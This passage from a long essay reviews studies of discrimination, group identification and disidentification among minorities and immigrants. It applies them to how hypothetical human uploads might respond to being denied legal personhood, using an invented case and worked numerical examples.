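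That detail is relevant to uploads, since a person could come to think "I am one of them" without becoming any fonder of the others. The students also resemble uploads in that most of them became a minority only when they moved. But with a sample of only 113 people, the study could easily have missed a weak effect in the reverse direction.

The closest test of an official refusal comes from Arizona, which in 2010 passed SB 1070, a law requiring local police to check the immigration status of people they had stopped, detained or arrested. Cadiz, Santos and Tibbe surveyed 891 Latinx pupils aged 10 to 14 at one middle school for *A Longitudinal Mediation Analysis of the Interrelations among Exclusionary Immigration Policy* (2023). In October 2011 the pupils rated from 1 to 9 how much the law affected them, their families, their friends and their community. Seven months later, those who had felt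 more affected had a stronger ethnic identity, allowing for its strength in October. Being Latinx was more central to how they saw themselves, and they felt better about being Latinx. The researchers had predicted that identity would weaken.

There are two reasons for caution. All the pupils lived under the same law, so the study compares pupils who felt more and less affected by it, and those who felt more affected may have differed in other ways, such as having relatives without papers. The researchers also measured identity and self-esteem in the same later survey, so although they claim that identity raised self-esteem, self-esteem could have strengthened identity instead. Cadiz and colleagues cite a study that avoids the first problem. It found that Latinx middle-school pupils surveyed at the height of a national debate about immigration were more likely to have begun exploring their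 ethnic identity than pupils of the same age in an earlier, calmer period.

### Where rejection did not have this effect

In other studies, identification with the minority stayed the same or fell. *The dynamics of ethnic discrimination, identities, and outgroup attitudes* (Jasinskaja-Lahti, Mähönen and Ketokivi, 2012) followed 127 Ingrian Finns, descendants of Finns who had moved to Russia between the seventeenth and early twentieth centuries. Their ancestry gave them the right to settle in Finland, and many expected to be accepted as Finns. Finns often doubted that they were Finnish, mainly because they spoke Russian.

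The researchers surveyed the migrants once in Russia and twice after the move. Discrimination was unrelated to how Russian they felt at any point, but those who met more discrimination than they had expected felt less Finnish (r = −.57). A similar study of Jewish migrants from Russia to Israel found that rejection pushed people toward the Russian community, so the Finnish result may not hold for all returning migrants. Jasinskaja-Lahti and colleagues thought that discrimination in Finland might have seemed so permanent that identifying with other Russian speakers offered no protection. If they are right, the model no longer applies once prejudice seems inevitable, and people may become resigned to it.

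Undocumented immigrants are the closest human parallel to uploads denied legal standing. Watkins, Cobb and colleagues (2024) surveyed 140 of them in the south-central United States during Donald Trump's 2015 campaign for *Ethnic discrimination, cultural identification, and well-being among undocumented Hispanic immigrants*. Those who perceived more discrimination identified less with both the United States and their own ethnic group. This was a single survey, so the direction is again uncertain, and people with a weak ethnic identity may simply have felt more exposed. But the lower identification with their own group is the opposite of what the model predicts. One possible explanation, which the survey did not test, is that people who fear deportation have good reason not to draw attention to their group. An upload whose owner could switch it off might be similarly cautious.

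Discrimination by people one meets every day also seems to weaken identity, at least among adolescents. *Inter-Relations Between Ethnic-Racial Discrimination and Ethnic-Racial Identity Among Early Adolescents* reports three waves of surveys of 387 young people, in which discrimination by other adolescents predicted less commitment to their ethnic group a year later, and less positive feeling about it. Karataş and colleagues surveyed 280 minority adolescents in Italy three times over about three months. Those who reported more discrimination by their peers later felt worse about belonging to their group, and those who felt worse about belonging later reported more discrimination. Both effects were small (.12 to .14). *Within-Person Fluctuations in Ethnic–Racial Affect and Discrimination-Based Stress* cites a study that surveyed Mexican-origin adolescents every year for six years. In years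 after discrimination had increased, they were less sure what their ethnicity meant to them and felt less positive about it.

A study that Cadiz and colleagues summarise may explain some of this disagreement. Armenta and Hunt asked Latinx adolescents separately about discrimination against their group and against themselves. Those who saw more discrimination against the group had a stronger ethnic identity, and those who had personally suffered more of it had a weaker one. Perhaps an insult aimed at one person makes membership feel like a burden, whereas an injustice to the whole group gives members something in common. If so, Ruth's upload might feel closer to other uploads because of a statute and further from them because of Martin's silence. This doesn't explain every finding, since another study linked personal discrimination in the first year of college to a stronger ethnic identity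 and higher self-esteem three years later.

Some studies find no effect of discrimination on ethnic identification. *Perceived discrimination and contextual problems among children and adolescents in northern Chile* reports no direct relation between the two. *Changes in Turkish- and Resettler-origin Adolescents’ Acculturation Profiles of Identification* covers 1,016 minority students in Germany. In the first survey, those who reported more discrimination were less likely to have a weak or middling ethnic identity, which fits the model. But discrimination did not predict whose identity would change over the next few years.

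Other evidence against the model concerns whether identification brings comfort. Ramos and colleagues list four conflicting studies: Sellers and Shelton, McCoy and Major (2003), Major, Quinton and Schmader (2003), and Eccleston and Major (2006). McCoy and Major argued that people already identify with their group when they experience discrimination, and that this makes the experience worse, because someone who cares a great deal about her group has more to lose when others despise it. But a larger body of evidence favours the comforting effect. In an interview published by Fordham University, a researcher who had pooled published and unpublished data on about 18,000 teenagers and adults said that a strong ethnic identity does soften the effects of discrimination.

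### How strong the link is

The evidence that discrimination harms people is much firmer than the evidence that it makes them identify more strongly with their group. *The consequences of perceived discrimination for psychological well-being* (2014) combined 328 results from 144,246 people and found an average correlation of −.23 between perceived discrimination and well-being. *The Immediate Effect of Discrimination on Mental Health* (Emmer et al., 2024) pooled 73 experiments with 12,097 participants, in which discrimination worsened mental health by 0.30 of a standard deviation. Both reviews support the direct harm that the model predicts. The evidence that discrimination increases identification comes from a handful of experiments and panel studies, several of which conflict.

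The correlation of .26 from 1999 gives some idea of the scale. If all of it were causal, which is a generous assumption, an upload with average attachment to other uploads would move to about the 60th percentile of attachment after coming to perceive one standard deviation more discrimination. That shift would be noticeable across a population, but most differences between individuals would still have other causes. Some uploads would join an association of uploads, and many would still think of themselves mainly in terms of their family or occupation.

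Discrimination seems most likely to strengthen identification with a minority when it is official, covers the whole group and strikes its members as unfair. A statute denying uploads personhood would meet all three conditions, so it would probably draw uploads together more than coldness from individuals would. The main reason for doubt is the study of undocumented immigrants, who also faced official hostility but identified less with their own group. If an upload has no legal standing, fear of its owner might counteract the effect of discrimination, and none of these studies measured which influence would be stronger.

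## When a shared refusal creates a new group, and when it does not

The African Americans and Latinx pupils in those studies already had a group to turn to, with relatives and friends in it. The first uploads would have no such group, so refusing them personhood would have to create one before it could strengthen anyone's attachment to it. If Ruth Dunmore's upload were the fourth ever made, the other three might be a retired judge in Oslo, a 31-year-old programmer and a farmer who had the same illness as Ruth. Apart from being uploads, they would have little more in common than strangers.

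### International students in Kansas

A student from Seoul and another from Lagos become international students when they enrol at an American university, though they may share no religion, first language or history. Schmitt, Spears and Branscombe (2003), in *Constructing a minority group identity out of shared rejection*, tested whether rejection by the host community could still make such students identify with one another.

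One study surveyed 99 international students at the University of Kansas about their origins, time in the United States, perceived prejudice and discrimination, self-esteem, and how strongly they identified with their home country and with international students. Danielidou (2009) explains the reasoning in *Predictors of Prejudice Perceptions and the Role of Group Identification*, a master's thesis that retested the study's idea. A student who feels rejected can turn to two groups. The home country is the older attachment, but other international students, unlike people back home, know what it is like to be an outsider on that campus.

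The results fitted this reasoning. Students who perceived more prejudice identified more with international students, and this identification offset some of the harm to their self-esteem. Perceived prejudice did not predict how strongly they identified with their home country. So the students seem to have moved towards the people who shared their exclusion, even though they had belonged to their home country for much longer. The lack of a link also means that rejection did not weaken their identification with home.

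Like the 1999 questionnaire, the study cannot show whether the perceived prejudice or the identification came first. With 99 participants, a correlation must also reach about .20 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a weak link with the home country.

Danielidou surveyed 98 international students, mostly in Britain, other European countries, Canada and the United States. Students who had personally experienced more prejudice identified more with international students (r = .35). Unlike the Kansas students, they also identified more with their own nation (r = .29), although that link was no longer significant in an analysis that included prejudice against the group. Danielidou found no support for a rival prediction, that students who felt bad about being foreign would play it down and think of themselves simply as university students.

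The new identity was fairly weak. On a scale from 1 to 7, students' average identification with international students was 3.4, compared with 4.1 for the nation and 4.3 for university students. Perceived prejudice accounted for only 9% of the variation in how strongly students identified with international students. A group can therefore form through shared rejection without mattering much to most of its members.

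In Danielidou's data, identification was linked to prejudice against the students personally, but not significantly to prejudice against international students in general (r = .16). Armenta and Hunt found the reverse among Latinx adolescents. The two kinds of prejudice were closely related in Danielidou's sample (r = .76), so her data can't separate them cleanly. But old and new groups may really differ. A Latinx teenager knows she is Latinx before she hears about a hostile law. A newly started upload may not understand that a law about uploads applies to it until a bank clerk turns it away. If so, a statute might at first do less to draw uploads together than its wording suggests, and individual refusals might do more.

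### How a law could turn a label into a group

Danielidou's explanation of the Kansas result draws on self-categorization theory, which the psychologist John Turner and his colleagues published in 1987. People start to see a set of individuals as "we" when the differences within the set look small beside the differences between it and everyone else. A simple version of the comparison is a ratio:

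average difference from outsiders ÷ average difference among members

Suppose Ruth's upload judges differences on a scale from 0 to 10. Taking age, work, politics and faith together, it puts the average gap between itself and another upload at 6. The gap between itself and a biological person is 7, because living on a computer adds a little. The ratio is 7 ÷ 6, or about 1.2, so "upload" is barely a useful category. Now Tennessee's statute applies. Any biological adult in the state can open a bank account and no upload can, which adds, say, 2 to every gap between an upload and a biological person and nothing to the gaps among uploads. The ratio rises to 9 ÷ 6, or 1.5. The uploads are no more alike than before, but they differ more from everybody else. (All these numbers are invented.)

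A statute would first give uploads a common label. Without a statute, people might use different words for an accurate emulation, a faulty one, a paused copy in an archive and a chatbot trained on somebody's diary. Officials enforcing a ban need a definition, and it would cover the judge, the programmer, the farmer and Ruth's upload. They would learn the official word when their forms were rejected, whether or not they would have chosen it.

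They would also lose the same rights on the same day, which would leave them with the same practical problems. Each would need someone to hold its money, a way to run on a computer it could not legally rent, and a lawyer willing to act for a client with no legal standing. The programmer's upload might already have solved one of these problems, so Ruth's upload would have a reason to ask it for advice before feeling any kinship with it. Kinship might develop from that contact.

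After that, each upload's prospects would depend on what happens to the others. If a court let the judge's upload keep its savings, Ruth's lawyers could cite the ruling. If the programmer's upload made two thousand copies of itself before an election, legislators would probably restrict Ruth's upload as well. Ruth's upload would have to care how strangers behaved if they were also uploads, and it might start telling them how to behave.

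This sequence could break down if uploads cannot talk to each other. The Kansas students shared a campus, but a firm that owns an upload can decide whether it has a network connection. Uploads that never meet could share a label and a set of lost rights without forming a group. The Korean student's family in Seoul had not rejected her, so rejection in Kansas gave her no reason to feel differently about them. Ruth's upload, by contrast, has older attachments to a husband, a daughter and a profession, and some of those people may be among those denying it personhood.

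The label itself might be too broad to unite those it covers. Tennessee's exclusion would put Ruth's upload in the same legal category as a chatbot and an office printer. If rejection draws people towards whoever is rejected alongside them, this statute would draw uploads towards AI systems, which might far outnumber them. Some uploads might accept that and think of themselves as digital minds. Others would find the comparison insulting and look only to other emulated humans, or insist that they had always belonged in the human category. The wording of the law would influence, but not determine, which group formed.

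### Whether the refusal seems fair

A shared label and a shared loss may not be enough to make uploads a group if they think the loss is justified. Jolanda Jetten and her colleagues' 2001 studies linked perceived discrimination with group identification among people with body piercings. In two later experiments with pierced participants, reported in 2013, they varied how widespread and how legitimate the discrimination appeared. The table shows the pattern they reported, with a comparable refusal for uploads in each case.

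| How the discrimination appeared | Commitment to other pierced people | A comparable refusal for uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate and rare | Baseline for the next row | One state makes newly created copies wait before they can vote |
| Legitimate and pervasive | Lower than when it was legitimate and rare | Every state does so |
| Illegitimate and rare | Relatively high | One state denies uploads personhood |
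| Illegitimate and pervasive | Relatively high, and no different from the row above | Every state does so |

Participants who read that discrimination was both widespread and justified were less committed to their group. In the first experiment, they identified less with other pierced people. In the second, they felt less outrage, liked a pierced victim of discrimination less, and were more willing to take out their piercings to pass as unpierced.

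The results for illegitimate discrimination are a problem for the simplest version of the rejection-identification model, in which people turn to their group because prejudice is pervasive. When the treatment seemed unfair, pervasiveness made no difference. Commitment may already have been close to its ceiling, or unfairness may matter by itself, in which case refusal of personhood by one state could affect an upload about as much as refusal by fifty. The experiments do support a narrower conclusion, that widespread discrimination weakens members' commitment to their group when they think they deserve the treatment.

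People choose to have piercings, which makes it easier for others to tell them that they brought the treatment on themselves. Ruth also made a choice, so a legislator could say that she knew the law when she paid for the scan, and her upload, remembering the decision, might partly agree. The argument is weaker for someone who uploaded before the law passed, and weaker still for someone whose only alternative was to die. It hardly applies to the second and third copies that a firm starts from Ruth's file without asking, because they remember agreeing to be scanned but never agreed to be the firm's property. An association of uploads would probably recruit more easily among these copies.

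If the results for piercings carry over to uploads, extending limits on copied votes to every state would make uploads feel less attached to one another if they consider the limits fair. They would also have less sympathy for an upload that complained about being turned away from a polling station. Refusing personhood would have the opposite effect, because few uploads would think it fair.

A legislature that restricted uploads' voting and also let firms own them might lose the benefit of having a good reason for the voting restriction. Ruth's upload could believe that copied voters are a real danger and still distrust the legislators who warn about them, if those legislators have just voted to let a firm own it. No experiment has tested a mixture of fair and unfair restrictions, but the unfair ones could plausibly make uploads distrust the fair ones too.

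Opinions about fairness can also change. Jetten, Iyer and colleagues (2013), in *How the disadvantaged appraise group-based exclusion*, point out that people regard many forms of unequal treatment as legitimate, but that researchers have mostly studied treatment its targets already considered illegitimate. If so, studies of rejection and identification mostly cover situations where identification is most likely, and probably make it look more common than it is.

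The reasons for banning uploads from voting could be tested in practice. Suppose Ohio bans them because nobody can count copies reliably, while Ireland gives each lineage a shared vote. If Ireland then holds four elections without trouble, uploads in Ohio that once accepted the ban would have much less reason to accept it. They would come to see it as illegitimate, and a group could form in opposition to it for the first time. A legislature could avoid this by reviewing the ban when the evidence changed.

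### Who is doing the refusing

Who does the refusing also seems to matter, though the evidence comes from an unusual group. *Who wants to silence us?* (Nera, Jetten and colleagues, 2022) reports three studies of people who may be labelled "conspiracy theorists", with 97, 364 and 747 participants. In the two smaller studies, other people had called the participants conspiracy theorists in the past, while in the largest, the researchers applied the label at the start.

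In all three studies, people who perceived more discrimination against conspiracy theorists identified more strongly as conspiracy theorists. They were also more likely to believe that the discrimination was itself a conspiracy. The researchers then tried to raise identification with invented opinion polls in which the public appeared to discriminate against conspiracy theorists, but the polls did not raise it. A Bayesian analysis gave moderate support to "no effect", which by the usual convention means that the data are three to ten times as likely if the polls have no effect as if they have some effect. Identification did rise when the researchers told participants in the largest study about discrimination by powerholders.

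The failure of the polls is a reason for caution about all the questionnaire studies. Perceived discrimination and identification were reliably correlated, yet increasing the discrimination people perceived from the public did not change their identification. Much of the correlation presumably arose because committed conspiracy theorists noticed more hostility. The result for powerholders is less certain, because it comes from one study of people who are probably quicker than most to suspect the powerful. An upload that had always trusted officials might react less.

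However, uploads wouldn't have to be very suspicious to think that someone powerful gained from their exclusion. A firm that owns Ruth's upload keeps the fees from its surveying work. If the firm had also lobbied for the statute, the upload could point to the firm's donations. It might then find evidence of a motive for the discrimination in the firm's accounts, whereas conspiracy theorists had to infer one.

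Whom uploads could blame for being denied personhood would depend on how the denial came about. If the state kept an old law whose definition predates uploading, there would be no vote or sponsor to blame. Ruth's upload might treat this as an oversight and write to its representative. Tennessee's statute has sponsors and a recorded vote, so an upload would know which legislators had excluded it, although they had robots and chatbots in mind. A new law passed after uploads existed, by legislators who had met some, would come closest to the condition that raised identification in the experiment.

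The right to vote is a more complicated case because the public might decide it directly, in a referendum. The study by Nera and colleagues probably does not imply that an upload would identify less with other uploads if 60% of the public voted to exclude it than if a committee did. Its participants read about the opinions of people who had no particular power over them, whereas the electorate, which includes every biological neighbour, would have power over uploads that cannot vote. Denying uploads the vote could therefore make ordinary hostility more likely to unite them as a group, because the people expressing it would also be governing them.

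Martin's silence fits neither description, because he has no official power over the upload and he is not the general public. An upload would probably take his rejection as a fact about Martin, at least until it met other uploads whose husbands had done the same.

### Whether an upload can leave

Tajfel and Turner predicted that members of a low-status group leave one by one if they can and otherwise act together. On this view, their response depends on how easily they can leave, which psychologists call permeability. The social psychologist Naomi Ellemers reviewed the research on this in 1993.

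An earlier experiment gave this prediction only partial support. In *Status protection in high status minority groups*, Ellemers, Doosje and colleagues (1992) divided 129 participants into two groups, supposedly by problem-solving style. The groups had no history, much like a group of newly made uploads. The researchers varied the groups' size and status and whether members could move to the other group, then measured how much participants valued and identified with their group.

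People found high-status groups more attractive than low-status ones, particularly when the group was a minority. Members of a high-status minority identified with it relatively strongly when they were free to leave. The researchers had also expected that being free to leave would weaken identification in low-status minorities, the case most relevant to uploads, but it did not. They suggested that people deal with unsatisfying membership in some other way.

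The experiment may have been too small to find the effect. Three factors with two levels each make eight combinations, so if each participant saw only one, there were about 16 people in each. Comparing two sets of 16 people reliably detects only very large differences, of about one standard deviation or more.

Later researchers studied these conditions outside the laboratory. Mummendey, Klink and colleagues (1999), in *Socio-structural characteristics of intergroup relations and identity management strategies*, examined permeability, legitimacy and stability in East Germany, and Verkuyten and Reijerse (2006), in *Intergroup structure and identity management among ethnic minority and majority groups*, examined how the same three combine. *Testing the basic socio structural assumptions of social identity theory* reports little and mixed evidence that such conditions determine which strategy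 people choose, but solid evidence that identification matters. Being unable to leave the group is therefore the least certain of the conditions, though it sounds plausible.

It also matters what counts as leaving a group. Armenta, Stroebe and colleagues (2017), in *Permeability of group boundaries*, separate moving to a different group, as when a player changes teams, from gaining higher social status. An upload cannot fully change groups, because no procedure would give it back a biological body. It might pass as biological by letter or telephone, but not at a bank that checks identity documents. An upload that passes also has a reason to avoid other uploads, like the pierced participants who were willing to take out their piercings.

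A state could open the second kind of exit by granting uploads standing individually. Ruth's upload might apply to a panel that tested its accuracy against her records, and receive legal personhood if it passed. Uploads with money and good lawyers would get through first, and they are the ones who would otherwise have organised the rest, so individual recognition might keep an upload movement small for some time. But uploads that failed the test, or whose owners would not let them apply, would have a clearer grievance than before. Voting rights could work similarly if a registered upload with no copies could apply for a ballot.

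Some uploads may not want to leave their group. They could see themselves as a privileged minority, with few legal rights but free from ageing, and compare themselves with biological people on ageing. In the 1992 experiment, members of a high-status minority held on to their group when they were free to leave it, so not many such uploads might accept a way back into ordinary status.

Biological people, meanwhile, can refuse the scan. In a state that denies uploads personhood, those who care most about keeping their property and vote might decline, or travel to have it done elsewhere. The uploads there would disproportionately be people who were desperate or had never cared much about legal status. The law would thus affect who belonged to the group as well as how they felt about it, and could leave them less inclined to organise than its critics imagine.

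What uploads want from biological people may matter too. *Minority goals for interaction with the majority* proposes that discrimination is more likely to sustain minority identification when members want distance from the majority. It reports four studies, including one with Polish immigrants in Scotland and one with international students in Australia that manipulated both the discrimination and the students' goals. If the proposal is right, Ruth's upload would be slow to join a separate group, because it wants the house, its clients and Martin back. Ten years of unanswered messages might change what it wants, and the same statute could then push it towards such a group.

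## Being refused as human: turning away from humanity or claiming it harder

Ruth Dunmore's upload will start out thinking of itself as human, whatever it comes to feel about other uploads. It remembers a childhood, a marriage and forty years of elections. A statute that classes it with software would deny it a membership it believes it already has. The international students in Kansas were in a different position, because nobody there told them they had stopped being Korean or Nigerian.

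Researchers have found that people react in two ways when others deny or doubt that they belong to a wider group. Some disidentify, withdrawing from the group, while others insist more firmly that they belong. Nearly all of this research is about belonging to a nation, so it can only suggest how people might feel about humanity.

### Withdrawing from the nation

The rejection-identification model is about attachment to a minority. In 2009 Jasinskaja-Lahti, Liebkind and Solheim proposed a companion model, the rejection-disidentification model, which is about attachment to the nation. In this model, immigrants who meet discrimination come to feel less a part of the country and, as a result, like its majority less. An eight-year study of 293 immigrants in Finland, mostly from Russia and Estonia, supported the model. The immigrants' attachment to their own ethnic group did not rise, and the researchers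 thought it might have been too strong at the start to grow much.

That explanation does not work for the Ingrian Finns, the migrants of Finnish descent who felt less Finnish after meeting more discrimination than they had expected. Before they left Russia, their average identification as Russians was only 2.93 on a scale from 1 to 5, so it had plenty of room to rise, but discrimination did not raise it. Jasinskaja-Lahti and colleagues found that the attitudes of migrants who met unexpected discrimination also became less favourable towards Finns (r = −.56), but the changes happened together. Across the whole sample, discrimination at one survey did not predict identification or attitudes at the next, so the study cannot show which came first.

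The word "unexpected" may be important, because people who move to their ancestors' country tend to expect a warmer welcome than they get. Jasinskaja-Lahti and colleagues cite a study of teenagers who moved from the former Soviet Union to Israel, in which those least prepared for discrimination adjusted worst.

Ruth's upload might be even less prepared than a migrant, who at least knows she is moving. The upload remembers lying down for a scan and then being Ruth somewhere else.

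### A broken contract

*When Psychological Contract Is Violated* (Jasinskaja-Lahti, Celikkol and colleagues, 2018) uses an idea from research on employment to explain why rejection turns people away. Employees hold beliefs about what they and their employer owe each other, many of them unwritten. If the employer breaks what an employee took to be a promise, the employee loses trust and stops identifying with the firm. The researchers suggest that immigrants have a similar understanding with their new country. They believe it has promised them equality and respect, and they will try to belong as long as they receive both.

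They tested this on 955 Russian speakers (482 in Estonia, 254 in Finland and 219 in Norway). Participants rated how unfairly the majority treated Russians, how much they felt part of the national society, how much they trusted the majority, and how warmly they felt towards it on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100.

Each extra point of perceived discrimination, on a scale from 1 to 5, went with feelings about 8.2 degrees cooler. The researchers split that difference as follows:

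| Route from discrimination to colder feelings | Degrees | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Through weaker identification with the nation | −2.49 | 30% |
| Through lower trust in the majority | −3.47 | 42% |
| Neither | −2.21 | 27% |

Lost trust therefore accounted for more of the coldness than disidentification did. An upload could still think of itself as human but become cold towards biological humans because it no longer expected them to treat it fairly.

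Perceived discrimination was associated with weaker national identification (r = −.42) but was almost unrelated to identification as Russian (r = .07). Identification as Russian may have had little room to rise here, since average agreement with statements such as "I am proud to be Russian" was above 4 out of 5.

Comparing the three countries could show whether the strength of a person's claim to belong made a difference. In Estonia 81% of the participants were second- or third-generation residents. In Finland they had been born in Russia or the Soviet Union, and most Russians in Norway were also first-generation migrants. Most of the links the researchers tested ran in the same direction in all three countries, though some were not statistically significant in every one. The exceptions involved trust. People who felt more Russian trusted the majority slightly less in Finland and slightly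 more in the other two countries, but none of these links was significant. Those who trusted the majority were readier to speak up against discrimination in Estonia and Norway but not in Finland.

The study surveyed each person once, so the causal order it proposes is an assumption. Someone who dislikes Estonians for other reasons may be quicker to call their behaviour discrimination. Only 39% of those approached in Finland and 33% in Norway took part, and people who had given up on the country might be less likely to answer a questionnaire about it.

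The idea of a contract fits uploads quite well. Ruth paid taxes and obeyed the law for forty years, and her upload will remember doing so. It would think it had kept its side of a bargain that the state abandoned on the day of the scan. A legislator could reply that the state made its promises to Ruth, who is dead. If broken expectations cause much of the harm, firms might reduce it by telling clients plainly what they would lose, though that would not make it any fairer to deny uploads personhood.

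### Evidence that discrimination comes first

Bobowik, Martinovic and colleagues (2017), in *‘Healthy’ identities?*, tested both models on much larger samples of 2,446 refugees in the Netherlands and 1,234 people who had moved to Spain by choice. According to UPV/EHU (2017), the Basque university that took part in the research, the refugees came from Iraq, Iran, Afghanistan and Somalia. The university also reports that the immigrants lived in the Basque Country and came from Bolivia, Colombia, Morocco, sub-Saharan Africa and Romania.

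Among both people who had fled and people who had chosen to come, those who perceived more discrimination identified less with the host country. Perceived discrimination was less consistently linked to ethnic identification. Both national and ethnic identification mostly went with greater well-being, so an immigrant who stops feeling Dutch or Spanish probably loses something useful.

Panel studies in Germany help show which changes come first. Fleischmann, Leszczensky and Pink (2019), in *Identity threat and identity multiplicity among minority youth*, surveyed adolescents from ethnic minorities three times at nine-month intervals. In general, those who identified more with their ethnic or religious group also identified more with Germany. But those who reported more frequent discrimination later felt less German, which in turn predicted a stronger minority identity.

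This is a different route to a separate identity from the one in the rejection-identification model, where discrimination pushes people straight towards their own group. Here, discrimination may first weaken the wider identity, and the minority identity then grows in its place. Ruth's upload could begin to think of itself mainly as an upload because it had stopped feeling human, rather than because other uploads offered it comfort. The German result also suggests that an upload could identify strongly as both human and upload until people started telling it to choose.

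*The Reactive Ethnicity Process Among New Immigrants in Germany*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's meeting in August 2026, used a survey called ENTRA, which interviewed recent immigrants more than once. It compares how much the views of people who met discrimination between interviews changed with how much everyone else's did. This method, difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between the two groups. Suppose rejection of German identity rose by 0.3 points among those who met discrimination and fell by 0.1 among the others. The estimated effect would be 0.4, even if the first group had been more sceptical of Germany all along. (These numbers are invented.)

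In the survey, immigrants who met discrimination came to reject German identity significantly more, while those who did not grew warmer towards Germany. The method assumes that, without discrimination, both groups would have changed in the same way. That assumption would fail if, for example, some immigrants lost their jobs, soured on Germany and then began to see discrimination. Still, the method gives stronger evidence than surveying people only once.

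The immigrants who met no discrimination are a poor guide to uploads because they had recently arrived and had a new identity to gain. An upload would start out fully attached to humanity, so kind treatment could only preserve that attachment.

### Indifference or rejection

It is unclear whether disidentification differs from caring very little. An immigrant who gives the lowest possible score to "I am glad to be a member of Finnish society" may have turned against Finland, or may never think about it. Most of the studies above measured how much people identified with the nation and counted a lower score as disidentification, so a low score could reflect either rejection or indifference.

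Becker and Tausch (2014) treat disidentification as active separation from a group. One part of it, detachment, may occur when the group violates a member's important values. Another, dissatisfaction, is a negative evaluation of membership. *Active rejection or passive indifference?* (2024) tested whether rejecting the nation differs from identifying with it weakly, in two studies in Serbia with 349 and 554 participants, and found no evidence that it does.

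Low identification can still be harmful. The Serbs who identified least with Serbia were more likely to see themselves as Europeans or world citizens and to want to emigrate. They also openly dehumanised other Serbs, even more than strongly identified Serbs dehumanised high-status foreign groups. When they explained themselves, they mostly described a mismatch between themselves and the typical Serb.

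These participants had not been refused membership of Serbia, so the results don't show what refusal causes. They do show that people can leave a group for a more inclusive one and still despise those they left behind. An upload that stopped calling itself human might call itself a "person" or a "mind", words that also cover biological people. That could be generous, or a way of looking down on them.

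### Claiming membership harder

Other people respond to doubts about their membership by trying to prove it. In *Where Are You Really From?*, Cheryan and Monin (2005) report five studies of what they call identity denial, which occurs when others do not recognise someone as a member of an important group that the person belongs to. They found that people see Asian Americans as less American than other Americans, that Asian Americans know this, and that they often face such doubts in daily life. Yet Asian Americans described themselves as no less American than White Americans did.

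When their American identity was denied, Asian Americans in Cheryan and Monin's last two studies displayed their knowledge of American culture and claimed to take part in more American practices.

The immigrants in Finland may have reacted differently partly because they started from a different position. An immigrant is still deciding how Finnish to become, and can stop. Someone who has been American all her life would have to give up part of her own history, and Ruth's upload is more like the lifelong American. Timing may also matter, since Cheryan and Monin recorded an immediate reaction, whereas the studies in Finland and Germany followed people for months or years. An upload might spend its first year producing evidence that it is human and withdraw only after nobody accepted the evidence.

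An upload would also struggle to know what evidence to offer. Asian Americans can show that they know American television or food, and a fair-minded listener will conclude that they are American. A language model can talk fluently about grandmothers, hunger and the 1980s, so an upload that did the same would prove little to a sceptic. Recalling something that only Ruth and her daughter knew would be more convincing, but only if the daughter were willing to listen.

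The law can also change how people understand a stranger's doubts. "Where are you really from?" may be a friendly question or a way of telling someone that she does not belong. Albuja et al. (2019) found that seeing such questions as prejudice is psychologically harmful, and that people's tendency to see them this way is associated with anti-immigration policies, though this does not prove that the policies caused it. Suppose a bank clerk asks Ruth's upload when it was first switched on. This could be a routine question in a state with no law on the matter, but in Tennessee it would remind the upload that the answer decides whether it can have an account.

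### Dominicans of Haitian descent

Whole groups can also respond to a legal refusal by insisting that they belong. In September 2013 the Dominican Republic's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that people born in the country to parents without regular migration status were not entitled to Dominican nationality, and applied this to births as far back as 1929. Most of the people affected were of Haitian descent. Many had grown up with Dominican papers and never lived anywhere else.

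Reconoci.do, a movement of young Dominicans of Haitian descent, was already campaigning against registry offices that withheld its members' documents. After the ruling, it kept insisting that they were Dominicans and demanding that the state recognise them. Its name plays on *reconocido*, Spanish for "recognised". Refusing membership to a whole group by law should draw a minority together, and the group did organise, but around the wider Dominican identity that the state had denied its members.

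The case shows what activists claimed in public, which may differ from how most of those affected felt. Anyone who had given up on the country would have had little reason to join the activists. Claiming to be Dominican was also the only argument likely to get people their papers back. Uploads would face a similar incentive, because their best legal argument is that they were persons before the scan. Ruth's upload might therefore tell a court that it was human even after it had stopped caring whether it was.

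### Why one refusal can have either effect

The economist Moses Shayo's model of identity choice helps to explain when people would withdraw and when they would hold on. Shayo (2009), in *A Model of Social Identity with an Application to Political Economy*, wanted to know why blue-collar American workers support less redistribution of income than German ones do. His answer was that people can identify with their class or their nation, and vote differently depending on which they choose. Someone who identifies with a group has the following utility:

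U = π − βd² + γS

Here π is the person's own material payoff, d is how distant they feel from the group's typical member, and S is the group's status. β and γ are positive weights on distance and status. A group is therefore more attractive when its status is high and less attractive when the person feels unlike its members.

To calculate d², Shayo scores a person and a group on several attributes, with the group's score on each being its members' average. He squares the difference on each attribute, multiplies it by a weight for how much attention people pay to that attribute, and adds up the results. The weights sum to 1. Distance can therefore grow either because people become more different or because they start paying more attention to an existing difference.

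The person's own payoff is the same whichever group they identify with, so it cancels out. They choose the wider group if:

γ × (wider group's status − smaller group's status) > β × (d² from wider group − d² from smaller group)

Shayo's model predicts that when a smaller group's status falls and nothing else changes, its members become more likely to identify with the wider group. His survey data fit this prediction, since poorer people are more likely to be nationalistic in almost all modern democracies. But poorer people are also the majority, so they are close to the typical member of the nation, whereas uploads would differ from the typical human in some respects.

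Suppose Ruth's upload considers two attributes, its body and its way of life. Body is 0 if biological and 1 if a computer. Way of life runs from 0 to 1, with high scores for people who have a job, a family and a town they know. The upload rates itself 1 on both. Humanity averages 0 on body, because there are too few uploads to change the average, and 0.8 on way of life. Other uploads average 1 on body but only 0.2 on way of life, because firms keep most of them on servers. Let β be 10 and γ be 1, and let humanity have a status of 6 and uploads a status of 4. All these numbers are invented.

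At first the upload hardly thinks about its body, so body gets a weight of 0.1 and way of life gets 0.9. The upload's squared distance is 0.1 × 1² + 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.136 from humanity and 0.9 × 0.8² = 0.576 from other uploads. Multiplying these by 10 gives the distance penalties in the first two rows of the table.

| Situation | Value of identifying with humanity | Value of identifying with uploads | Choice |
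|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 6 − 1.36 = 4.64 | 4 − 5.76 = −1.76 | Humanity, by 6.40 |
| Refusal lowers only the uploads' status, to 1 | 6 − 1.36 = 4.64 | 1 − 5.76 = −4.76 | Humanity, by 9.40 |
| Refusal also raises the weight on body to 0.7 | 6 − 7.12 = −1.12 | 1 − 1.92 = −0.92 | Uploads, by 0.20 |

In the second row, the state has made uploads poorer and less respected, and Ruth's upload has more reason than before to think of itself as human. In the third, officials and neighbours have also made it constantly aware that it runs on a computer. It now feels far from humanity and closer to the other uploads, and identifies with them even though their status is no higher.

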